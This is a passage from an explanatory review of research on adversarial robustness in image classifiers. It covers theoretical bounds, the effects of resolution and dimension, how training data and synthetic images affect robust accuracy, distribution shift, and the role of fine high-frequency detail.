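The bound's weak point is its dependence on U. For a change of length 1.74, the bound drops to zero once U exceeds about 146,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a class can easily exceed that value. A class spread evenly over a box whose sides are just 0.4% shorter than the cube's already has a density of about 220,000.

Classes of photographs are confined much more tightly, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also note that image distributions become more peaked as the number of pixels grows. A class is called localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is only about e^(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions and λ is a positive number. U is then at least about e^(λn). If γ is the mean squared change, the bound becomes roughly

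1 − e^(n(λ − πγ)).

When λ is larger than πγ, this lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative. Adding dimensions then pushes it further below zero.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that localisation is also a precondition for robustness. They scale images to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier gives the right label under every change up to length ε for a share 1 − δ of all images, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most C × e^(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because robustly classified images must lie at least ε inside the region with their label, and in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball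 by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

Localisation is not enough, since two classes might occupy the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues also require separation. A robust classifier exists if each class has its own small set and few of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set.

One of their examples is a sphere on which one class is concentrated around a pole, within a distance of 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The density at the pole is infinite, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues vacuous. A flat boundary works well because a change of length 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the polar class across it, and almost none of the other class, which lies mostly near the equator. Such results show that a robust classifier exists, but do not generally provide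 a way to find one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real image classes are. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 synthetic pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

For each class, they drew the smallest box around the images whose sides follow the class's principal axes, and calculated λ from its volume. These are the averages over classes:

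| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A typical side of the box is 0.45 long when λ = 0.80 and 0.05 long when λ = 2.91. At 96 by 96 pixels, the average VegSeed class would fit into about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ of the cube's volume.

The figures are rough. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the researchers kept the images small and made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. In most classes, the boxes therefore describe altered copies of a few hundred photographs. A 96 by 96 pixel image has 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of images, which makes the narrowest sides of the box look shorter than they are. For roughly Gaussian data, this would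 add about 0.4 to λ, too little to explain a rise from 0.80 to 2.91.

Even with a large error, the bound would be too weak to be useful. With λ = 0.80, it is informative only for mean squared changes above 0.80/π, or about 0.25. That is a typical change of 0.5 to every colour value, enough to turn any image into a plain grey square. Typical attacks in the same study needed mean squared changes of between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Concentration of measure therefore does not explain why these attacks work, but the weakness of the bound does not prove that a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier would also require the classes to be well separated, which nobody knows how to check for real photographs.

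### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues also asked what happens to the best possible classifier when an image gains pixels but no information. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a 28 by 28 image becomes 56 by 56.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" proves that enlarging images of digits does not change the best achievable robustness per pixel. If changes of length ε fool every possible classifier of the original digits with probability at least p, then changes of length bε fool every possible classifier of digits enlarged b times in width and height with probability at least p, and vice versa. The enlarged image has b² times as many pixels, so a change b times as long has the same mean squared size per pixel.

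The proof converts a classifier for large digits into one for small digits, and vice versa. A large-digit classifier can handle small digits if they are enlarged first, which turns a change of length ε into one of length bε. A small-digit classifier can handle large digits if each block is averaged first, which turns a change of length bε into one of length ε or less. An attacker gains nothing by changing pixels in the same block by different amounts, because averaging removes the differences. Shafahi and colleagues note that one could derive an analogous result from any image classification problem.

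Real networks followed this theorem only after adversarial training. Each time the digits doubled in width and height, from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 and then 112 by 112, the adversarially trained network for that size withstood changes about twice as long. With ordinary training, the network for enlarged digits was far easier to fool than the network for the originals, even by Euclidean length, although the theorem allowed it to be harder to fool by that measure. Since the limit per pixel is the same at every size, the whole deterioration comes from training, as it did with the enlarged CIFAR-10 images of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

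*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a less regular pattern when images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 were resized by a different method, interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. Networks generally became less robust as the images grew, but under most attacks they were also less robust at very small sizes.

Dimension alone also doesn't explain why classifiers are easier to fool on some datasets than on others. Digit images at 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. But Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to fool than digit classifiers, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which are less localised and therefore have a lower U. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For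 example, digit images are nearly pure black and white, so turning one digit into another takes a larger change.

### Widening the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study extra dimensions in a mathematical model. Their data vary in d dimensions and form clusters, each with one of two labels. They place the data in a D-dimensional space, preserving distances, then shift each cluster by a random offset that extends into all D dimensions. The dimension gap, g = D − d, is the number of extra dimensions.

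They prove that a two-layer network, trained until it converges, labels new points correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as D grows. But with high probability, an attack that uses only the g extra dimensions can fool it. The largest change this attack makes to any coordinate is at most of the order of

d × √(2 log 2g) / (c × g × τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the offset in each coordinate and c is the share of clusters with the rarer label. Under the theorem's assumptions, τ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√D. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the limit falls roughly as √(log g/g). The corresponding limit on Euclidean length levels off instead of falling to zero, so the attack mainly becomes thinner, spread over more coordinates.

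The weakness comes from the offsets. After training converges, each first-layer unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training points, including their offsets. For ordinary data, the offsets add a near-constant amount to the unit's input, but an attacker can change that amount. Melamed and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to starting weights that training never altered. Haldar and colleagues argue that those weights become negligible with enough training. In their simulations, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights helped only slightly.

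One test of the idea added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide turns a 28 by 28 image into a 34 by 34 one, which raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distances between images. The wider the border, the smaller the change needed to fool a convolutional network, although the Euclidean length of that change levelled off, as the theory predicts. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern when the max norm of the change was limited. The border carries no information about the digit, but the network can use its constant grey in its calculation, and an attacker can then alter that grey.

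Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, inserted rows and columns of constant pixels between the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced accuracy to 0%. When the researchers reset the inserted pixels to their original constant after the attack, accuracy recovered to 86.25%, so the attack had evidently worked mostly through the added pixels. This does not show that the reset is a working defence, because an attacker who knew about it would have concentrated on the original pixels. The experiment also does not establish that the added pixels made the network more fragile, because the network without them had a robust accuracy of only 0.01%.

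Haldar and colleagues also used real photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet. They scaled the photographs to three sizes and trained ResNet-18 networks on each size for 20 passes through the data. Accuracy averaged about 99% over 30 runs.

| Image size | Ambient dimension | Intrinsic dimension, five neighbours | Intrinsic dimension, two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
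| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The ambient dimension grew 25-fold, while the estimated intrinsic dimension grew by less than 10%. The networks for larger images were more vulnerable to attacks that changed each colour value by up to 16/255. This agrees with the theory, but the estimates of intrinsic dimension are weak evidence that the larger photographs contain no additional variation. Distances between photographs depend mostly on their coarse content, so methods based on nearest neighbours can easily miss fine texture. The networks may have become more vulnerable because of the wider gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension, the extra detail, or both.

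Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training should close the gap because the training images, together with all the allowed changes to them, fill every dimension. They did not test this interpretation.

### 192 networks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They shrank the images in VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the same pictures appear at every resolution. At each resolution they trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder. Each classifier came in four versions: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and input denoising. This makes 64 networks per dataset and 192 in total.

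The attack repeatedly changed an image in the direction that raised the loss, with settings chosen to find the smallest change that fooled the network. The researchers recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. The table compares the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns are calculated from the mean squared change.

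| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Fall | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ → 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The required mean squared change fell with each increase in resolution, and the pattern was similar at success rates other than 90%. For ResynthDB at 400 pixels, the typical change was less than half the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

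By the Euclidean length of the change needed, however, the same networks became harder to fool. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 39. The mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the necessary length had stayed constant, and not at all if robustness per pixel had stayed constant. The most robust networks lie between these two cases. Some ordinarily trained networks did worse than either, with the mean squared change on ResynthDB falling about 90-fold for MobileNet and 130-fold for ResNet-50.

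Attackers who wanted a particular wrong label had to change the image more than those who would accept any wrong label. Averaged over the possible labels, the mean squared change they needed was about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels, and 2.3 to 3.9 times as large at 400 pixels. The researchers prove that the extra change needed vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but their proof, like the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, assumes a bounded density.

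Adversarial training produced the most robust network in all but one case, but it did not remove the effect of resolution here, although it had for enlarged digits. The training settings may partly explain this. Training used up to 200 attack steps of size 0.01. If that size is a Euclidean length, as is usual for this kind of attack, each training image moved by at most 2 at every resolution. The mean squared change from a move of that length is 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, so the networks for large images would have been trained to withstand much smaller changes per pixel.

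The CLIP classifiers resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so the encoder receives the same number of values whatever the original resolution. Even so, the mean squared change needed to fool the ordinarily trained version on Food-30 fell 6.5-fold as resolution rose. The extra detail in the sharper images might explain this, as might the attacker's finer control over them, but the number of values entering the encoder cannot.

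Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have not established the cause, but they name three possibilities: high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real image data and the properties of neural networks.

### Limits set by the data and weaknesses of training

Half of the averaging argument for enlarged digits also applies to real photographs, which narrows these possibilities. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels shrinks a 256 by 256 photograph to 64 by 64. This can reduce the mean squared size of a change to the image but never increase it. A classifier that shrinks its input this way and then applies a 64 by 64 network is therefore just as accurate as that network and at least as robust per pixel. So adding pixels to images cannot lower the best possible robustness per pixel at a given accuracy.

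The networks in the experiment fell well short of this. On ResynthDB, the most robust network for 256-pixel images withstood a mean squared change only one-eleventh as large as the most robust network for 64-pixel images did. The comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, which is not quite the same as averaging blocks. Still, the extra dimensions alone did not make such a loss of robustness unavoidable.

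The loss could occur because training misses a more robust solution, as happened with the enlarged digits. It could also be a trade-off for higher accuracy. Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that copied pixels lack, such as the texture of a seed or the faint traces an image generator leaves. A network that uses this detail can classify more images correctly, but an attacker can overwrite a faint cue with an equally faint change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect was strongest for ResynthDB because that task relies on weaker cues. Their networks for larger images were typically more accurate on unaltered images, so they could still classify more images correctly overall when the changes were very small.

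With strong adversarial training, higher resolution can even raise robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports tests of eight networks that the researchers had trained adversarially on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. All eight were most robust on test images of 256 or 288 pixels a side, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. These are the accuracies of one of the largest networks:

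| Largest change per value | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain comes from higher ordinary accuracy. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, about 74% were still classified correctly after changes of 4/255, at both 224 and 288 pixels. With changes of 8/255, that share fell from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320, and the larger images were then worse overall. The researchers changed only the size of the test images and did not retrain the networks, so the results do not show how robust a network trained at 320 pixels would be. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did retrain networks in their test on real photographs, and the full-size images also did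 better there.

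## How far does more training data help?

More training images usually make a classifier more reliable, but the gain depends heavily on which images developers add. Collecting more images of the same kind gives ordinary photographs closer neighbours in the training set. Collecting images from other sources, such as drawings or photographs taken at night, means that fewer inputs are unfamiliar in use. Developers can also alter the images they already have, for instance through adversarial training, which adds points just off the data manifold.

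No realistic number of images can fill pixel space, or let a network generalise just by assuming that nearby points in that space should have similar outputs. When more data helps, it must therefore do so by changing what the network learns about images in general.

### A task in which robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy. They analysed an artificial task in d dimensions with two classes, whose averages are θ and −θ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. Each example is its class average plus independent bell-curve noise in every coordinate. The noise's standard deviation, σ, can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), and d^(1/4) is about 7.4 when d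 is 3,072, so the noise can be several times stronger than the signal in any one coordinate. The noise fills all d dimensions, so the task lacks the dimension gap that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied.

A classifier can learn this task from a single example. It uses the example's coordinates as weights, reversing their signs if the example comes from the second class, and labels a new point by the sign of its weighted sum. The faint pattern adds up over thousands of coordinates, while the noise mostly cancels. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this classifier gets at most 1% of new points wrong.

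The classifier's weights also contain the noise of its one training example, and an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε can exploit every weight. Averaging n examples before using them as weights reduces that noise. The researchers prove that the average gives a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times

ε²√d,

for values of ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d. The proof considers the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from n examples. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples, whatever network or training method they use.

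The square root of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions is about 55, but robust accuracy may not take 55 times as many images, because the constants are unspecified and ε² reduces the number further. A direct calculation for the averaging classifier gives a better idea of the gap. It assumes that each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, that ε is 0.25, and that the noise grows with d^(1/4).

| Dimensions | Noise, σ | Ordinary error, one example | Error under attack, one example | Examples needed for at most 1% error under attack |
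|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4.0 | 0.04% | 28% | 3 |
| 150,528 | 10.6 | 0.03% | more than 99.9% | 9 |

Robustness does need more data here, and the need grows with the number of dimensions. But the numbers are small, and with these values the lower bound for all algorithms is less than one example at both sizes, which any training set meets. The theorem describes how the need for data grows in very high dimensions and gives no figure for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that the bound might not apply to real images, because their noise may be weaker or a network's design may already favour the right kind of pattern.

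A second artificial task shows that the number of examples needed depends on the form of the data. Every coordinate is 1 or −1, and it matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, even under attack. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robust accuracy on them, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

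A CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of several datasets. On SVHN, a house-number dataset with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

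### Extra and synthetic images

Adding training images raises robust accuracy, as expected if a shortage of images limits adversarial training. RobustBench is a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An early copy, Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, lists the same large network trained with and without extra images. With the extra images, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.14% to 65.87%, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

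Later work relied mostly on synthetic images from diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results for several amounts of synthetic data. The networks are all versions of WideResNet, a standard convolutional design. An epoch is one round of training.

| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
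|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Only the rows for 1 million and 20 million images use the same network, and the 20 million run was three times as long. Longer training alone probably explains little of the difference, since going from 400 to 800 epochs with 1 million images added only 0.6 points. The returns also diminish, as the first million images came with a gain of almost 9 points and the next 19 million with about 3.

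These gains are evidence against the idea that CIFAR-10 simply has too few images. The diffusion model that made the synthetic images was trained only on CIFAR-10, so its output contains no new observations of cats or trucks. The 50,000 original images must already have contained enough information to reach a robust accuracy of about 70%, but ordinary adversarial training failed to extract it. In the Gaussian task, synthetic examples could not beat the lower bound, because the bound also covers algorithms that generate their own examples.

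A likely explanation is that diffusion models have a built-in bias that suits photographs, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, and that the images they generate pass some of this bias on to the classifier. Huang and colleagues transferred some of this knowledge without synthetic images. During adversarial training, they rewarded the classifier for making its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 55.27% to 57.71%, and ordinary accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%.

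### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and on the number and quality of its training images. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings produced images of different quality. The researchers then fitted formulas to the resulting losses, including

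L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols apart from the loss L are fitted constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. Poorer images make both B and E larger, so a large supply of bad images leads to a worse final result than a large supply of good ones.

According to the formulas, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few images. With good synthetic images, the best way to use extra computing power was to increase network size and the number of training images at about the same rate. A network with 79 million parameters, chosen and trained on this basis, reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous record among WideResNets trained with the same amount of computation was 70.69%, from a network more than three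 times as large. The researchers' best network, trained on 300 million different synthetic images mixed with real ones, reached 73.71%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The prediction is uncertain because it extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from their best network, which needed just over 10²¹ operations.

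To find out what the remaining errors were, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. If people would also correctly label every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement between the two figures could easily be a coincidence, because that assumption is generous, three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

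The study is more convincing when it argues that some attacked images no longer clearly depict the labelled class. The researchers used the labels from the three people and GPT-4 to judge that this was true of 727 of the 2,629 images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A random change of 8/255 per colour value is faint, but an attack on a robust network can use a change of that size to draw part of another animal on an image of only 32 by 32 pixels. More training data cannot correct these errors, because the original label is no longer the right answer. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

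*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of RobustBench, reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10. None of the CIFAR-10 networks in the survey is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, but the difference between the two networks is small.

The last increase in robust accuracy, from 73.71% to 75.28%, required no new images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a network that is already trained. Before each activation function, a simple non-linear step inside the network, it replaces every value close to its average with the average itself. Small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can use them. Removing them accounted for this 1.57-point gain and left ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged.

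Robust networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks do. Bunzel compared CIFAR-10 networks that withstand changes of 8/255 with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust network classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

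### Image-text models and new kinds of picture

Outside security, the more common problem is distribution shift, such as when a classifier trained on photographs receives drawings. CLIP, whose original version was trained on 400 million captioned images, handles such shifts much better than networks trained on ImageNet alone, even when both are equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Fang and colleagues traced this advantage in 2022 mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training images.

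Diverse images could help because the model learns something general from them, or because they include pictures very like the test images. To test the second possibility, Mayilvahanan and co-authors (2023) removed the images most like the test images from a large web collection, until it was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is, and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so such images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

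*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a later study by the same group, removed whole visual styles from the training data. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs lost much of their accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions. CLIP's training data therefore need to include pictures similar in style to a test image, but not close copies of it. This supports a modest version of the low-density argument, in which a "region" is a kind of picture rather than a small box in pixel space.

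Filling such regions with web images takes a great many images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and co-authors counted how often thousands of concepts appear in the training data of image-text models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so each further gain of the same size required several times as many examples. A rare bird species may remain rare in the data however large the collection becomes. This is a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons.

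*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included several versions of CLIP, its successors SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and PaliGemma, which answers questions about images. The attacks were visible alterations, such as shifted colours, overlaid patterns, noise and artistic renditions, rather than tiny changes found using the models' internals. The researchers measured how often these alterations made each model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly.

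That failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. But the models with more training images also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the failure rate by 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in images reduced it by only 0.46. At that rate, going from the smallest training set to the largest would reduce the failure rate by about 2 points.

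The 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality, and no regression on so few models can reliably separate all of these, so this result does not prove that data hardly matters. Zimmerli and colleagues found that, within a given CLIP design, the versions trained on more images were almost always more robust. The choice of images also mattered. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of altered ones. The SigLIP models were nearly as robust, but were trained on about 155 times as many images.

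In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) had more control over the gaps in the data. They trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets, using 19 methods. Pretraining on ImageNet helped most consistently when some values of an attribute, such as the colour of a shape, were scarce in training but common in the test. When an attribute was correlated with the label in training but not in the test, the best method was to add copies of the training images in which a generative network had changed that attribute. No method was best for every dataset and every shift, so developers need to know which kind of gap their data have.

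### Noise, rotation and falling resolution

A model trained on a large dataset can still be sensitive to changes that are rare in that dataset. Li and colleagues took CLIP and networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze their internal features, and trained only a final linear layer for each new task. On clean handwritten digits, these models did as well as networks trained from scratch on the digits. But at the lowest noise level tested (a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1), the accuracy of CLIP's convolutional version dropped over 40 percentage points more than that of the networks trained from scratch.

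The researchers suspect that this kind of noise is very rare in the photographs that CLIP and ImageNet models learn from. Rotation, which is more common, did less damage. The pretrained models were slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, but much better at large ones.

They also tested the models on photographs of 15 kinds of bird. They shrank each photograph and enlarged it again to 256 by 256 pixels, reducing the intermediate size by a fifth at each step, to 205 pixels, then 164. CLIP generally lost more accuracy than the ImageNet models as resolution fell and as noise increased, although it had learned from far more images. One reason may be that the bird photographs came from ImageNet, which gave the ImageNet models an advantage unrelated to the size of their training set. Lowering the resolution can itself cause a distribution shift for a model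 trained on sharp images.

Altered copies can fill such a gap, but they may not help much beyond the alterations used in training. Li and colleagues trained small networks on clean digits and digits with a noise level of 0.08, then tested them with stronger noise. With ordinary training, the three networks that did best at a noise level of 0.32 classified 77.8% of digits correctly at that level, 47.7% at 0.40 and 26.5% at 0.48. Choosing the networks by their accuracy at 0.32 inflates the first figure, but the accuracy of much larger networks also fell steeply at the same noise levels, from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%.

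Training on clean and very noisy digits generally made networks robust to all the milder noise in between. Training on upright and strongly rotated digits was unreliable, and could make networks worse at recognising digits rotated by small angles. When the researchers darkened CIFAR-10 photographs and added the grain typical of low light, training on the most extreme versions reduced accuracy on mildly darkened photographs and even on the originals.

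Adversarial training has similar limits. In an example in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the RobustBench guide, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog. Three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%, and the one also trained on extra images was not the best of them. Fog is a large exception, since the same guide says adversarial training helps on average over a wider set of corruptions.

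### Varying resolution and training-set size together

According to the sparse-data argument, networks for large images are fragile because their training sets are sparser in a larger space. If so, these networks should need more training images to become as robust per pixel as networks for smaller images, and enough extra images should remove the disadvantage. A direct test would train networks at several resolutions and training-set sizes, then attack each one to compare their robustness per pixel.

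The large studies of training data do not settle this question. Bartoldson and colleagues kept every image at 32 by 32 pixels, and Zimmerli and colleagues used each model's standard input size. Pope and colleagues varied both resolution and the number of training images, but they tested only unaltered images.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction under adversarial attack by enlarging CIFAR-10 images. Their results count against it, because adversarially trained networks did as well on the larger images as on the smaller ones without extra training images. However, the enlargement only copied existing pixels, and a network may well need more examples to learn which details it can rely on in real high-resolution photographs.

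## Which fine details do models rely on, and do they fail under shift?

Image networks rely partly on fine detail, some of it nearly invisible to people, and they often fail when that detail changes. They also rely on broad areas of colour and brightness, the shapes of small parts, and backgrounds. Changes to these also cause failures.

"Fine-grained" has three meanings in this debate:

- High spatial frequency, as in fur or sensor noise.
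- Weakly predictive cues, meaning faint patterns that are informative mainly when added up.
- Distinctions between similar classes, such as two species of sparrow.

A detail can be fine in one of these senses but not in another. A slight tint across a whole photograph is a weak cue, but it has a low spatial frequency. Two similar bird species may differ in a large patch of colour. The claim that networks fail on fine detail is usually about spatial frequency, but much of the evidence for it concerns weak cues.

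### Why a small change is larger at high frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each of which rises and falls in brightness at a fixed rate across the picture. The Fourier transform calculates the amplitude of every wave. Low-frequency waves produce broad light and dark areas, and high-frequency waves produce texture, noise and the sharpness of edges.

In photographs, the power of a wave (its squared amplitude) falls roughly as 1 over the square of its frequency, according to earlier measurements cited in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017). The typical amplitude therefore falls roughly as 1 over the frequency.

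Suppose the amplitude at some low frequency has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. At a frequency 100 times higher, the standard deviation is 0.01. A change of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation at the low frequency but a whole standard deviation at the high one.

If the amplitudes were independent and followed bell curves, changing one of them by δ would lower the natural logarithm of the density by

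δ²/(2σ²)

on average, where σ is the standard deviation at that frequency. For a change of 0.01, this is 0.00005 at the low frequency and 0.5 at the high one. A drop of 0.5 is nothing unusual, but the drops add up. Shifting 1,000 high-frequency waves by one standard deviation each lowers the log density by 500, which divides the density by about 10²¹⁷.

If two changes to a photograph have the same Euclidean length, the one that alters fine detail usually moves it to a point where the probability density of natural images is much lower. This is a fact about natural images, and it does not follow from distances and volumes in pixel space.

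### What the Gaussian picture leaves out

The calculation does not take labels into account. Low density at a frequency does no harm if the classifier does not use that frequency, so the harm also depends on the weight the classifier gives each frequency.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) analyses two Gaussian classes with opposite averages and the same variances. If the frequencies vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by μ/σ², where μ is the class average at that frequency and σ² is the variance. A faint pattern can therefore get a large weight if photographs vary little at its frequency.

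For example, suppose the class averages are ±0.5 at a low frequency, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.01 at a high frequency, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 0.5 and 100. An attacker who may change each amplitude by 0.02 has very different effects on a classifier that uses both frequencies and one that uses only the low one:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
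|---|---|---|
| Both frequencies | 87% | 25% |
| Low frequency only | 69% | 68% |

The fine cue is more reliable than the coarse one on ordinary images, but less reliable under adversarial attack. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability in their model is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction, whereas photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. In the same model, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if fine detail varied more than it does, which reduces the weight the classifier gives to that detail.

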